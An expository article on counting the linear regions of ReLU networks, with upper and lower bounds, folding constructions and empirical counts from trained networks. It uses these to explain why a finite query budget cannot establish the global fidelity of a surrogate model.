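# Linear regions of ReLU networks and the limits of query budgets for checking surrogate models

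## What surrogates, linear regions and query budgets are

A neural network is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them. One common remedy is to build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network, and read that instead. A surrogate might be a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. To find out how well it imitates the network, people run both models on a set of inputs and compare the outputs. Each input to the network, together with the output it returns, is a *query*.

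Suppose an analyst runs a million queries, finds that the surrogate matches the network every time, and reports that the surrogate is globally faithful. Whether this evidence supports that claim depends on how many different behaviors the network has across its possible inputs, and how many of those the queries sampled. For ReLU networks, these behaviors can be defined exactly and, in small cases, counted by hand.

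### A network small enough to draw

ReLU is short for rectified linear unit. It is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates two steps: it takes weighted sums of its inputs, adding a constant to each, and then applies ReLU to every result. A weighted sum plus a constant is an *affine* function (people often say "linear" and mean this). One such sum with its ReLU is a neuron, and a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs is a hidden layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the whole thing as

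f = T⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T⁽¹⁾,

where each T is an affine map, σ applies ReLU to every coordinate, and d is the number of hidden layers. No ReLU follows the last map.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and one hidden layer of three neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, y)
- h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1)

Its output is f(x, y) = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

Each neuron is on (has a positive output) on one side of a line and off on the other. The three lines are the vertical axis, the horizontal axis, and the diagonal through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two axes cut the plane into four quarters, and the diagonal cuts every quarter except the lower left in two, which makes seven pieces. Three neurons have eight on/off combinations, but one of them can't occur because x and y would have to sum to more than 1 with neither of them positive.

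Inside the triangle between the axes and the diagonal, the first two neurons are on and the third is off, so f = x + y. Across the diagonal, all three neurons are on, so f = x + y − (x + y − 1) = 1 throughout that region. The formulas for the other five pieces can be found the same way.

| h₁, h₂, h₃ | Where | f(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | triangle between the axes and the diagonal | x + y |
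| on, on, on | upper right, beyond the diagonal | 1 |
| on, off, off | lower right, short of the diagonal | x |
| on, off, on | lower right, beyond the diagonal | 1 − y |
| off, on, off | upper left, short of the diagonal | y |
| off, on, on | upper left, beyond the diagonal | 1 − x |
| off, off, off | lower left | 0 |

Each *activation pattern* in the first column specifies which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. The set of inputs that share one pattern is an *activation region*. Activation regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. This is because each neuron restricts the region to one side of a line, and combining such restrictions cannot produce a dent.

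The same reasoning applies to each layer of a deeper network. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, its outputs are affine functions of the input, so the second layer's conditions also have straight lines as boundaries. Across the whole input space, the lines from later layers bend, but only where they meet the line of a neuron in an earlier layer, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows.

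### Activation regions and linear regions

A *linear region* is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. Hanin and Rolnick define linear regions as the connected pieces that remain after removing every input at which the network's slope jumps. This definition depends only on the function the network computes, so linear regions can differ from activation regions, which are defined by which neurons are active.

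In the network above, the activation regions and linear regions coincide because the seven affine functions are all different. If we change the output to h₁ + h₂, the third neuron still switches at the diagonal, so there are still seven activation regions. But the output's affine function no longer changes there, so only four linear regions are left. Hanin and Rolnick mention two ways this can happen in larger networks. A whole layer may be off over part of the input space, so that the earlier neurons have no effect on the output there. Or a coincidence among the weights may make the functions on two neighbouring regions equal. They prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that for typical weights the two counts are close.

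Stargalla and colleagues give an example in which the counts differ a good deal. Their network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, but two of them occur only along half of the horizontal axis, so only five regions have any area. The network computes −y on three of these five, and those three join into one linear region that is not convex, which brings the total to three linear regions.

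The same paper lists six definitions of "linear region" that researchers have used, no two of them equivalent, which give this small network 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 or 3 regions. A reported number of linear regions therefore depends on the definition used. Researchers usually count activation regions, because those are easier to find. Linear regions matter more for checking a surrogate, because a surrogate only has to reproduce the function. An upper bound on activation regions is also an upper bound on linear regions, but a large number of activation regions shows that the function is complicated only to the extent that few of them merge.

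### What "faithful" leaves out

To make a surrogate, one usually chooses some inputs, records the network's outputs on them, and fits a model from some readable class to those pairs (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding surrogate explanations*). *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate matches the network.

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate imitates a network, which is easily confused with how accurately it predicts real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a small ReLU network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and an ordinary linear regression fitted to the data accounted for 78%. For anyone who wanted a simple model of insurance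 costs, the regression was therefore a better choice than the surrogate.

Even as a statement about imitation, "this surrogate is faithful" is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a useful account of what is missing. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs of people in a dead fish.) The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate that someone fits for a task, and a task has three parts:

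- a distribution μ over queries, which fixes what the surrogate has to get right
- a class E of admissible surrogates, such as trees of depth five
- a discrepancy measure D, which scores the gap between the surrogate's answer and the network's

The quality of a surrogate e is its average discrepancy from the network, L(e) = E[D(network's answer, e's answer)], over queries drawn from μ. In the paper, a query can also be an intervention, such as setting an internal neuron to some value and observing the output. Someone who can only run the network can make only input-output queries, and μ is then the probability distribution of the test inputs, called the *query distribution*.

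The paper maintains that no choice of the three is correct independently of the purpose. The word "faithful" has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen, but after that, which surrogate is best is a matter of fact. In the small network's case, the rule list "if x + y is below 1, answer x + y; otherwise answer 1" is perfect on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so it will match the network on any number of queries drawn evenly from that square. If the queries are drawn instead from the larger square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the rule list is off by more than 0.1 on about 70% of inputs.

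That 70% is a *disagreement rate*, the probability under a stated distribution that the surrogate and the network differ by more than a stated tolerance. The network and the surrogate were the same for both figures.

Another surrogate, which adds the absolute values of x and y and caps the total at 1, also matches the network everywhere on the unit square. At the input (2, −3), the network returns 2, the rule list returns −1 and this other surrogate returns 1, but queries from the unit square cannot distinguish the two surrogates. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the task is not *identifiable*, because more than one admissible surrogate achieves the best possible score. Narrowing the query distribution can make this worse but cannot improve it, because testing fewer inputs can add surrogates with a perfect score but cannot remove any.

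All million queries from the unit square land in two of the seven regions, which explains what went wrong. The *region coverage*, the share of regions with at least one query in them, is 2/7. The *unseen mass* is the probability that a new input falls in a region no earlier query has visited. It is zero if the new input also comes from the unit square, and 3/4 if it comes from the larger square. The *redundancy ratio* is the share of queries that add no new region. If n inputs fall in m different activation regions, it equals (n − m)/n, which here is 0.999998. The ratio is this high partly because the first two neurons are on for practically every input in the unit square. This makes them *persistent neurons* for that query distribution, and in practice only the third neuron switches on and off.

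### Average agreement and global fidelity

*Global fidelity* means agreement within a stated tolerance on every input of a stated domain, which is a much stronger property than a low disagreement rate. The rule list has global fidelity on the unit square, with a tolerance of zero. We know this from the formula rather than from the million queries. The square contains parts of two regions, and the rule list has the right function on both.

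We can add a fourth neuron to the network, h₄ = max(0, x + y − 1.999), with an output weight of 10,000. Within the unit square, this neuron is active only in a triangle at the top right corner with an area of 0.0000005. At the corner itself, the network now returns 11, while the rule list still returns 1. The disagreement rate is at most 5 in ten million at any tolerance, and a million random queries have about a 61% chance of all missing the triangle. The analyst from the beginning would therefore more likely than not find no disagreement, even though the surrogate is wrong by a factor of eleven at the corner. Without further assumptions, random sampling can bound the disagreement rate but not the worst error. A weight of 10,000 would look odd in an ordinary trained network, but somebody who wanted to hide a behaviour could put one there.

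Most published fidelity scores are averages. Eshbaugh uses a standard one, 1 − E[(f − g)²]/Var(f), where f is the network, g is the surrogate, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Using Californian house prices, he trained a network of 128 ReLU neurons on the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate scored about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. A single score for the whole population would have hidden the weaker match in poor districts.

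Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest stating the area a surrogate is supposed to cover, and point out that a smaller area allows a simpler or more accurate surrogate. They call the size of this area "coverage", which is unrelated to region coverage. A surrogate can be meant for the entire input space even if its queries reached almost none of the regions.

### Three networks and four budgets

Two inputs fit on paper, and real cases do not. Three networks will serve as examples.

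Network A has 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and a single output. A lender might train a network roughly like this on ten figures about each loan applicant. Network B has hidden layers of the same size but 784 inputs and ten outputs. Each input is one pixel of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each output corresponds to one digit.

Network C is a component of a language model, with 768 inputs, one hidden layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons, and 768 outputs. These are the dimensions of a feed-forward block in OPT-125M, according to the size table in *μ-MoE* (2025). OPT-125M is the smallest of a family of openly available language models from 2022, and Hugging Face's *OPT* lists ReLU as the family's default activation. Researchers still use the OPT design. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026), for example, trains small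 models that use a scaled-down version of it and keep the ReLU.

The *query budget*, written N, is the number of queries one can make. Ten thousand (10⁴) is a plausible budget when each query costs money or goes through a slow interface. A million (10⁶) is ordinary for a test run. Anyone with a copy of a small network can make a billion (10⁹). For B, that takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which one modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

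The fourth budget is a deliberately overgenerous upper limit. It assumes that someone uses as much computation on queries as goes into training a leading AI model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's AI transparency law, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which a general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model". One query to B takes 59,008 multiplications (784 × 64, twice 64 × 64, and 64 × 10) and about as many additions, or roughly 1.2 × 10⁵ operations in total. Dividing 10²⁶ by this total gives about 8 × 10²⁰ queries, which rounds to 10²¹.

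| Network | Hidden neurons | Conceivable on/off patterns | Operations per query | Queries for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 2¹⁹² ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| B | 192 | 2¹⁹² ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| C | 3,072 | 2³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁹²⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

Frontier training runs now exceed the threshold. Bhatia (2026) reports in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ operations to train. That would raise the ceiling for B to nearly 10²², but a factor of about ten makes little difference next to the other numbers in the table.

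The third column counts every combination of switches, including those that no input produces, like the eighth combination in the small network. How many occur depends heavily on the number of inputs, which is why A and B share their hidden layers. Poyiadzi and colleagues check a two-input toy example with a grid of points over the whole range of the data, and they warn that this is for illustration only. Such a grid is infeasible for B, where even two grey levels per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶.

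All of these counts are exact only for networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex for any activation of this kind. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which many language models use, have no linear pieces, so a network that uses them is generally not exactly affine on any region of input space.

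OPT as a whole is not piecewise linear, even though it uses ReLU. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) writes OPT's feed-forward block as ReLU(LN(M)W₁)W₂, where M is the incoming data, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and LN is a normalisation step that divides by a quantity computed from the input. This division is not piecewise linear, and neither is attention, which mixes information between words using weights built from exponentials. Network C therefore starts just after the normalisation and stops before the next attention step. A region count can at best describe a piecewise linear approximation to a complete language model. Disagreement rates and the statistics of random samples still apply unchanged to the complete model, because they don't depend on regions.

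## Bounding the number of regions from the architecture

Networks A and B each have 192 hidden neurons, which gives 2¹⁹² conceivable on/off patterns. A can produce only a tiny fraction of them because it has just ten inputs. For B, which has 784 inputs, a similar argument rules out only about 72% of the patterns. Both results depend only on the number of inputs and the layer widths, so anyone can work them out without access to the weights.

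### One layer

With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a line. With three inputs it switches along a plane, and with n inputs along a *hyperplane*, a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions. Counting the activation regions of a one-layer network therefore means counting the pieces into which m hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space. That number is at most

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

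where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m, and is zero if i is larger than m. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, brought this formula into the study of ReLU networks from geometry, where it follows from a 1975 theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky.

Hyperplanes produce the maximum number of regions when they are in *general position*. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. In n dimensions, any p of the hyperplanes (with p no larger than n) must meet in a flat set of n − p dimensions, and no point may lie on more than n of them. *Generic* weights, meaning weights that satisfy no special equations, always give general position. If a layer's weights are not generic, an arbitrarily small change can make them so.

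The formula comes from adding one hyperplane at a time. Suppose m hyperplanes are already in place. They cut across the new one and divide it into pieces, just as they divide the whole space, but with one dimension fewer. The new hyperplane therefore consists of R(m, n − 1) pieces. Each piece passes through one old region and splits it in two, so

R(m + 1, n) = R(m, n) + R(m, n − 1).

There is one region when there are no hyperplanes or when the dimension is zero. The recurrence gives the sum above from these starting values because C(m + 1, i) = C(m, i) + C(m, i − 1), which is Pascal's rule.

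In the plane, a new line that crosses m old ones is cut into m + 1 segments and adds m + 1 regions, so zero to four lines make 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 regions. The three-neuron network drawn earlier has 7. In three dimensions, the first three planes make eight regions. They cut the fourth plane into seven pieces, which brings the total to 15, one short of 16.

The count doubles with each added hyperplane until there are as many hyperplanes as dimensions, and after that it less than doubles. When m ≤ n, the sum contains every C(m, i) and equals 2ᵐ. All 2ᵐ on/off patterns occur in this case if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. An input produces a given pattern if it makes each neuron's weighted sum (constant included) equal +1 where the neuron should be on and −1 where it should be off. These conditions are m linear equations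 in n unknowns, and independence guarantees a solution.

The first layer of A has 64 neurons and ten inputs, which allows 1.8 × 10¹¹ regions, about one in a hundred million of the 2⁶⁴ patterns. The first layer of B has 64 neurons and 784 inputs, so all 2⁶⁴ patterns occur. C's single layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, so the sum ends at the binomial coefficient C(3072, 768) and comes to about 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸.

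B's later layers depend on the image only through 64 weighted sums of its pixels. The pixel values can therefore change in at least 720 independent directions without affecting any neuron. For counting regions, we can treat B as a network with 64 inputs, so a larger image would not raise the maximum number of regions.

### How later layers split regions

Within each region of the first layer, a second-layer neuron switches along at most one hyperplane. This boundary bends where it crosses into a neighbouring region, and it can consist of disconnected pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with one input, x. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), and a neuron in the second layer computes max(0, 4h₁ + 2h₂ − 3). This neuron is on when x is below −½, off between −½ and ½,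 and on again above ½. Because it switches twice, the network has five activation regions, whereas three neurons in a single layer would give at most four.

Every later layer divides some of the existing regions in this way, divides each one differently, and leaves the others whole. It never merges two activation regions, because inputs with different patterns in the first layer still have different patterns in the whole network.

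### Three upper bounds

The crudest bound is 2ᴺ, where N here is the total number of hidden neurons. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) derives it from the fact that each region has its own on/off pattern. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

Guido Montúfar published a better bound in 2017, which Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, restate and prove again. It applies the one-layer formula to each layer in turn:

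1. Write down the number of inputs n₀ and the layer widths n₁, n₂, …, n_L.
2. For each layer l, find d_l, the smallest of n₀, n₁, …, n_(l−1).
3. Add up C(n_l, 0) + C(n_l, 1) + … + C(n_l, d_l).
4. Multiply the results for all the layers.

The reason for step 2 is that an affine map can't increase the dimension of its input. After a layer of width 5, for example, the data within any region fill at most five dimensions, however wide the next layer is. Layer l can therefore split each region that reaches it into at most as many pieces as n_l hyperplanes can make in d_l dimensions.

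For A, d_l is 10 in every layer, so the bound is (1.84 × 10¹¹)³, or about 6.2 × 10³³. This is smaller than 2¹⁹² by a factor of 10²⁴. For B, the three values of d_l are 784, 64 and 64, so each layer contributes a factor of 2⁶⁴ and the better formula still gives 2¹⁹².

Serra and colleagues improve on it by taking into account that a neuron that is off outputs zero, which also removes a dimension. If only three neurons of a layer are on throughout a region, the layer's output there has at most three dimensions, and no later layer can restore the rest. Their bound is the sum of

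C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over every list of whole numbers (j₁, …, j_L) in the index set J. A list belongs to J if, for every layer l,

0 ≤ j_l ≤ min(n₀, n₁ − j₁, …, n_(l−1) − j_(l−1), n_l).

One can read j_l as the number of neurons that are off in layer l. The other n_l − j_l neurons are on, and their number limits all later layers. Where the geometry does not determine how many neurons are off, the proof assumes the fewest possible, so the result is still an upper bound.

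As an example, take a network that Serra and colleagues draw, with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each. It has 20 activation regions, and both the earlier bounds give 64. The index set brings the bound down to 30:

- The first layer makes one region with both neurons on. Its image still has two dimensions, so the second layer can cut it into four. The third layer can cut one of these into four, two into three each, and the last (where the second layer is entirely off) not at all. That makes 11.
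- Two regions have one first-layer neuron on. Their images are at most one-dimensional, so the second layer cuts each into at most three and the third layer cuts each of those into at most three. That makes 18.
- In the fourth region both neurons are off, the later layers receive a constant, and nothing splits. That makes 1.

The improved bound for B is about 0.28 × 2¹⁹², or 1.8 × 10⁵⁷. The bound for A does not change. Each term in its sum has at most ten neurons off in any layer, and the 54 or more that stay on are more than enough for ten dimensions.

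The order of the layers also matters, because a narrow layer limits the number of regions more when it is near the input than when it is near the output. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. For two hidden layers with n₁ and n₂ neurons, and at least as many inputs as either layer has neurons, their bound simplifies to C(n₁ + n₂, 0) + … + C(n₁ + n₂, n₁). This formula allows up to 4,192,510 regions for an MNIST network with 18 neurons followed by 4, but at most 9,109 for one with 4 followed by 18.

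These bounds assume that each layer receives only the output of the previous layer. In their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note that skip connections, which carry data past a layer, also carry dimensions past a bottleneck. They also describe a tighter bound that can't be computed from the architecture alone, because it uses the trained weights to find neurons that can never switch between active and inactive.

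### Folding, and a lower bound on the maximum

An upper bound might be far higher than the number of regions the architecture can reach. Checking this requires constructing a network with many regions, as Montúfar and colleagues did in 2014.

Their idea is to fold the input space. Two neurons are enough to compute |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which lays the negative half of the number line on top of the positive half. The next layer then gives the same output at x = 3 and x = −3, so one new boundary in the folded space becomes two in the original. *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) compares this to children's paper-cutting, where a few cuts in a folded sheet make an elaborate pattern when it is unfolded.

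Network A has 64 neurons per layer and ten inputs, so each input can have six neurons to itself, with four left over. Six neurons can fold an axis into six segments that each map onto the interval from 0 to 1. Folding all ten axes this way makes 6¹⁰ boxes, about 60 million, that each map onto the same unit cube. The second layer folds that cube again, which brings the count to 6²⁰ boxes, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The third layer instead cuts the cube with 64 hyperplanes in general position, which makes 1.8 × 10¹¹ pieces. These cuts appear in every box, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²⁶ regions.

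In general, if every layer is at least as wide as the input, the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Serra and colleagues found a way to get one more segment out of each group of neurons, provided every layer is at least three times as wide as the input. That replaces the 6 by a 7 for A and raises its lower bound to 1.5 × 10²⁸. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025), which deals with networks whose weights take only three values, returns to the 2014 construction and writes out its formulas layer by layer.

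B's layers are narrower than its input, so neither formula applies directly. But a network can give zero weight to most of its input pixels. If B uses only 32 pixels, the 2014 formula gives 1.9 × 10³⁸ regions, and if it uses only 21, the improved formula gives 1.5 × 10⁴².

These constructions need carefully chosen weights, but the weights don't have to be exact. Montúfar and colleagues point out that linear regions have volume, so a small enough change to the weights doesn't destroy any of them. The weight settings that produce this many regions therefore make up a positive, though possibly very small, share of all settings.

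### The bounds for A, B and C

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs; hidden layers | 10; 64, 64, 64 | 784; 64, 64, 64 | 768; 3,072 |
| All on/off patterns, 2ᴺ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 10⁹²⁵ |
| Montúfar's product bound | 6.2 × 10³³ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |
| Upper bound of Serra and colleagues | 6.2 × 10³³ | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |
| Improved lower bound on the maximum | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁴² | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |
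| 2014 lower bound on the maximum | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |
| Activation regions from the first layer alone, generic weights | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |

The true maximum for A lies in a range spanning a factor of about 400,000. For B the factor is about 10¹⁵, so the often-quoted 2¹⁹² may greatly overstate how many regions the architecture can produce.

C has no gap because it has a single layer. Crossing a boundary in C switches one neuron on or off, which changes the slope of the output unless the neuron affects no output. Its activation regions are therefore also linear regions, and with generic weights their number is the same before and after training.

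Splitting the 192 neurons across three layers instead of putting them all in one raises the maximum number of regions for A but lowers it for B. With one layer, A could have at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ regions, far fewer than three layers allow. B could have all 2¹⁹², which three layers cannot reach. Serra and colleagues prove that a single layer always has the higher maximum when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total.

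### The floor under the first layer

The last row of the table is the most useful for checking a particular network, because it applies to that network rather than to the most complicated one of its size. If B's first-layer weights are generic, B has at least 2⁶⁴ activation regions (about 2 × 10¹⁹), however training has changed the later layers, because those layers can only add regions.

Anyone with access to the weights can check this quickly by computing the rank of B's first weight matrix, which has 64 rows, one for each neuron. If the rank is 64, meaning the rows are linearly independent, all 2⁶⁴ patterns occur. If the rank is r, at least 2ʳ patterns occur. Pruning a neuron's weights to zero or copying one neuron's weights to another lowers the rank, but there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to do so.

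The lower bound counts regions across the whole input space, including images with negative pixels or pixels brighter than white. Solving the 64 equations for a given pattern may well produce such an image. The square from 0 to 1 contained parts of only two of the small network's seven regions, and the cube of valid MNIST images may contain no part of many of B's regions. C's 10⁷⁴⁹ may also include many regions that its inputs never reach, because a normalisation step keeps those inputs within a limited range.

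Restricting the domain to a bounded set doesn't lower the maximum number of regions. Pascanu and colleagues show that one can shrink and shift any arrangement of hyperplanes until every region intersects a ball of radius 1. Rescaling the first layer's weights does the same for a deep network. A smaller count on a bounded domain therefore has to come from the particular network's weights, not its architecture.

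Convolutional layers need their own formula because they apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at many positions, which usually prevents their hyperplanes from being in general position. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the exact maximum for one layer and proved that random weights reach it on average. A layer with three inputs and eight filters that each span two neighbouring inputs has 16 neurons and at most 585 regions, while the ordinary formula would allow 697.

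The results for networks with several convolutional layers are only bounds, which can be far apart. In one two-layer example, the lower bound was 4,680 and the upper bound was 819,115, while sampling two billion random inputs found 4,822 regions. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) lists similar results for other designs, including networks that operate on graphs.

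### What an upper bound cannot show

Suppose every weight and constant in B's second layer is negative. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so every second-layer neuron is off for every input, and B returns a constant, which gives it a single linear region. The upper bound of 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ and the lower bound of 2⁶⁴ activation regions still hold for this network, but a surrogate that always returns the same constant has perfect global fidelity. Any negative values would have this effect, so the example doesn't depend on a coincidence among the weights.

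The fact that this network can have 10⁵⁷ regions therefore does not prove that no short rule list can match it. A proof would need a lower bound on the number of linear regions in the actual network, and even that might not be enough, because the regions might have a lot in common. Pascanu and colleagues stress that the functions on different regions of a deep network are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. In the folding construction, an enormous number of regions are copies of a much smaller set.

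The upper bounds are more informative when they are small. A network with two inputs and one layer of ten neurons has at most 56 regions, few enough for someone with the weights to compare the surrogate on every one. For larger networks, the maximum is a poor guide to what training produces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, conclude that the number of regions in practice is probably far below the maximum, even after training.

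## Estimating how many regions a trained network has

Networks with close to the maximum number of regions need precise coordination between their layers, and small errors in the weights ruin that coordination. Hanin and Rolnick show this with a network that Matus Telgarsky designed in 2015. It has one input and uses only 3k + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth graph with 2ᵏ teeth, so 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth.

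The teeth come from the same kind of folding that Montúfar and colleagues use in their construction. The first stage makes a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and each later stage turns every slope into a complete tooth.

When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases (the constants in the weighted sums), the number of linear pieces fell sharply. Each stage doubles the number of pieces only if every slope crosses the height at which that stage folds. Noise shortens some slopes and moves that height. A slope that no longer crosses it isn't split, and the network also loses the teeth that later stages would have made from it.

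### Why extra layers add few regions

In any network with one input, a region ends where some neuron switches on or off. The weighted sum that feeds a neuron in a later layer is a zigzag function of the input, and the neuron's bias sets the height at which the neuron switches. The neuron creates many regions only if the zigzag crosses that height many times. This requires either very steep slopes, so that the zigzag swings over a wide range, or a bias that happens to lie within a narrow band of small swings. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither is likely at the start of training, when the weights are random, and that training has difficulty producing either. If slopes are moderate and biases are spread out, each neuron adds roughly the same number of boundaries per unit length, whichever layer it is in.

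With n inputs, a corner of a region is a point where n boundaries meet. If the network has H hidden neurons, there are C(H, n) ways to choose the n neurons whose boundaries meet, or about Hⁿ/n! when H is much larger than n. If each choice produces a roughly constant number of corners per unit volume, the number of regions per unit volume also grows like Hⁿ/n!, regardless of the number of layers.

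Hanin and Rolnick's theorem makes this precise for a network with random weights, one output and no shared weights. It has four conditions:

1. The weights have a continuous probability distribution.
2. So does any set of biases, even when all the weights and the other biases are known.
3. The neurons are not too steep on average. If z(x) is a neuron's weighted sum at input x and ∇z(x) is its gradient (the list of its slopes in each input direction), then for every m ≥ 1 the mean of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most (C_grad)ᵐ, for some constant C_grad.
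4. The biases do not bunch together. Given everything else in the network, the joint probability density of any k biases is at most (C_bias)ᵏ, for some constant C_bias.

There is then a number T, which depends only on C_grad and C_bias, such that in every sufficiently large cube of inputs

average number of activation regions per unit volume ≤ (T × H)ⁿ / n! if H ≥ n, and ≤ 2ᴴ if H ≤ n.

The second case is just the crudest of the architecture bounds. The first case improves on it, but it bounds an average over random networks, and the theorem does not give a value for T. There is also no guarantee that C_grad and C_bias stay small during training. The theorem is therefore hard to apply to a particular trained network.

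Hanin and Rolnick use a heuristic to get a usable estimate. Under the usual random initialisation, the gradients of the neurons have the same spread in every layer, so a neuron in the third layer should divide the input space about as finely as one in the first. A deep network should then have about as many regions as a one-layer network with the same number of neurons. The one-layer formula, R(H, n), gives that number. They support this estimate with experiments rather than a proof.

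### Counts in networks trained on MNIST

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of several shapes, including one the same size as B, on MNIST until they classified 95–98% of the test images correctly. They then counted the regions along straight lines through the origin and a random training image, using 100 lines in each of six training runs. Before training, the number of regions along a line was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

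*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* counts regions in whole planes, each passing through the origin and two random training images, and averages over five planes in each of ten runs. The count began at about H²/2, which is 18,432 for 192 neurons, and again changed little in 20 epochs. For a network of B's size, the other paper gives H², or about 40,000, in a square around three training images. That figure is only an order of magnitude, so the two are compatible.

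Hanin and Rolnick also measured how far a typical input is from the nearest boundary. They drew 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance in each pixel as the MNIST images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/H and 1.5/H, or 0.002 to 0.008 in units of pixel value for 192 neurons. Real training and test images gave similar results. However, individual distances in a network with four layers of 16 neurons ranged over many orders of magnitude, so some regions are far smaller than others.

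### Harder tasks and training without labels

Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a network develops more regions when the task requires them. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels, which forces the output to change abruptly between neighbouring points. For two-dimensional inputs, the expected number of regions before training was 96²/2, or 4,608. Memorising more points increased the count, but never beyond a small multiple of the starting value. At the highest difficulty, the network failed to learn and the count did not increase.

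In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied more severe failures in the same kind of network. They counted every region inside the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs and found about 1,150 before training. After 50,000 epochs on 500 randomly labelled points, there were about 4,200. With 10,000 points there were about 40, and the network had no useful boundary between the two classes. The reported variation between random seeds is suspiciously small (often within ±3 before training), so the trend deserves more trust than the individual figures.

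The effect was similar but weaker with three inputs. The cube from −1 to 1 held about 12,700 regions at the start. After 100 epochs, it held about 12,200 with 10,000 points and 6,200 with 100,000 points. A low region count can therefore be a sign that a network has failed to learn its task, and few people would want to imitate such a network, even though doing so may be easy.

Qi and colleagues also compared what networks can represent with what they learn. On a straight line, a network with layer widths n₁, …, n_L has at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) linear pieces. By this bound, five neurons in three layers could be enough for a function of one input with 16 pieces. But the smallest three-layer networks that learned such a function to within 0.02 had 144 neurons. None of the networks they tried, which had up to 192 neurons, learned a function with 24 pieces.

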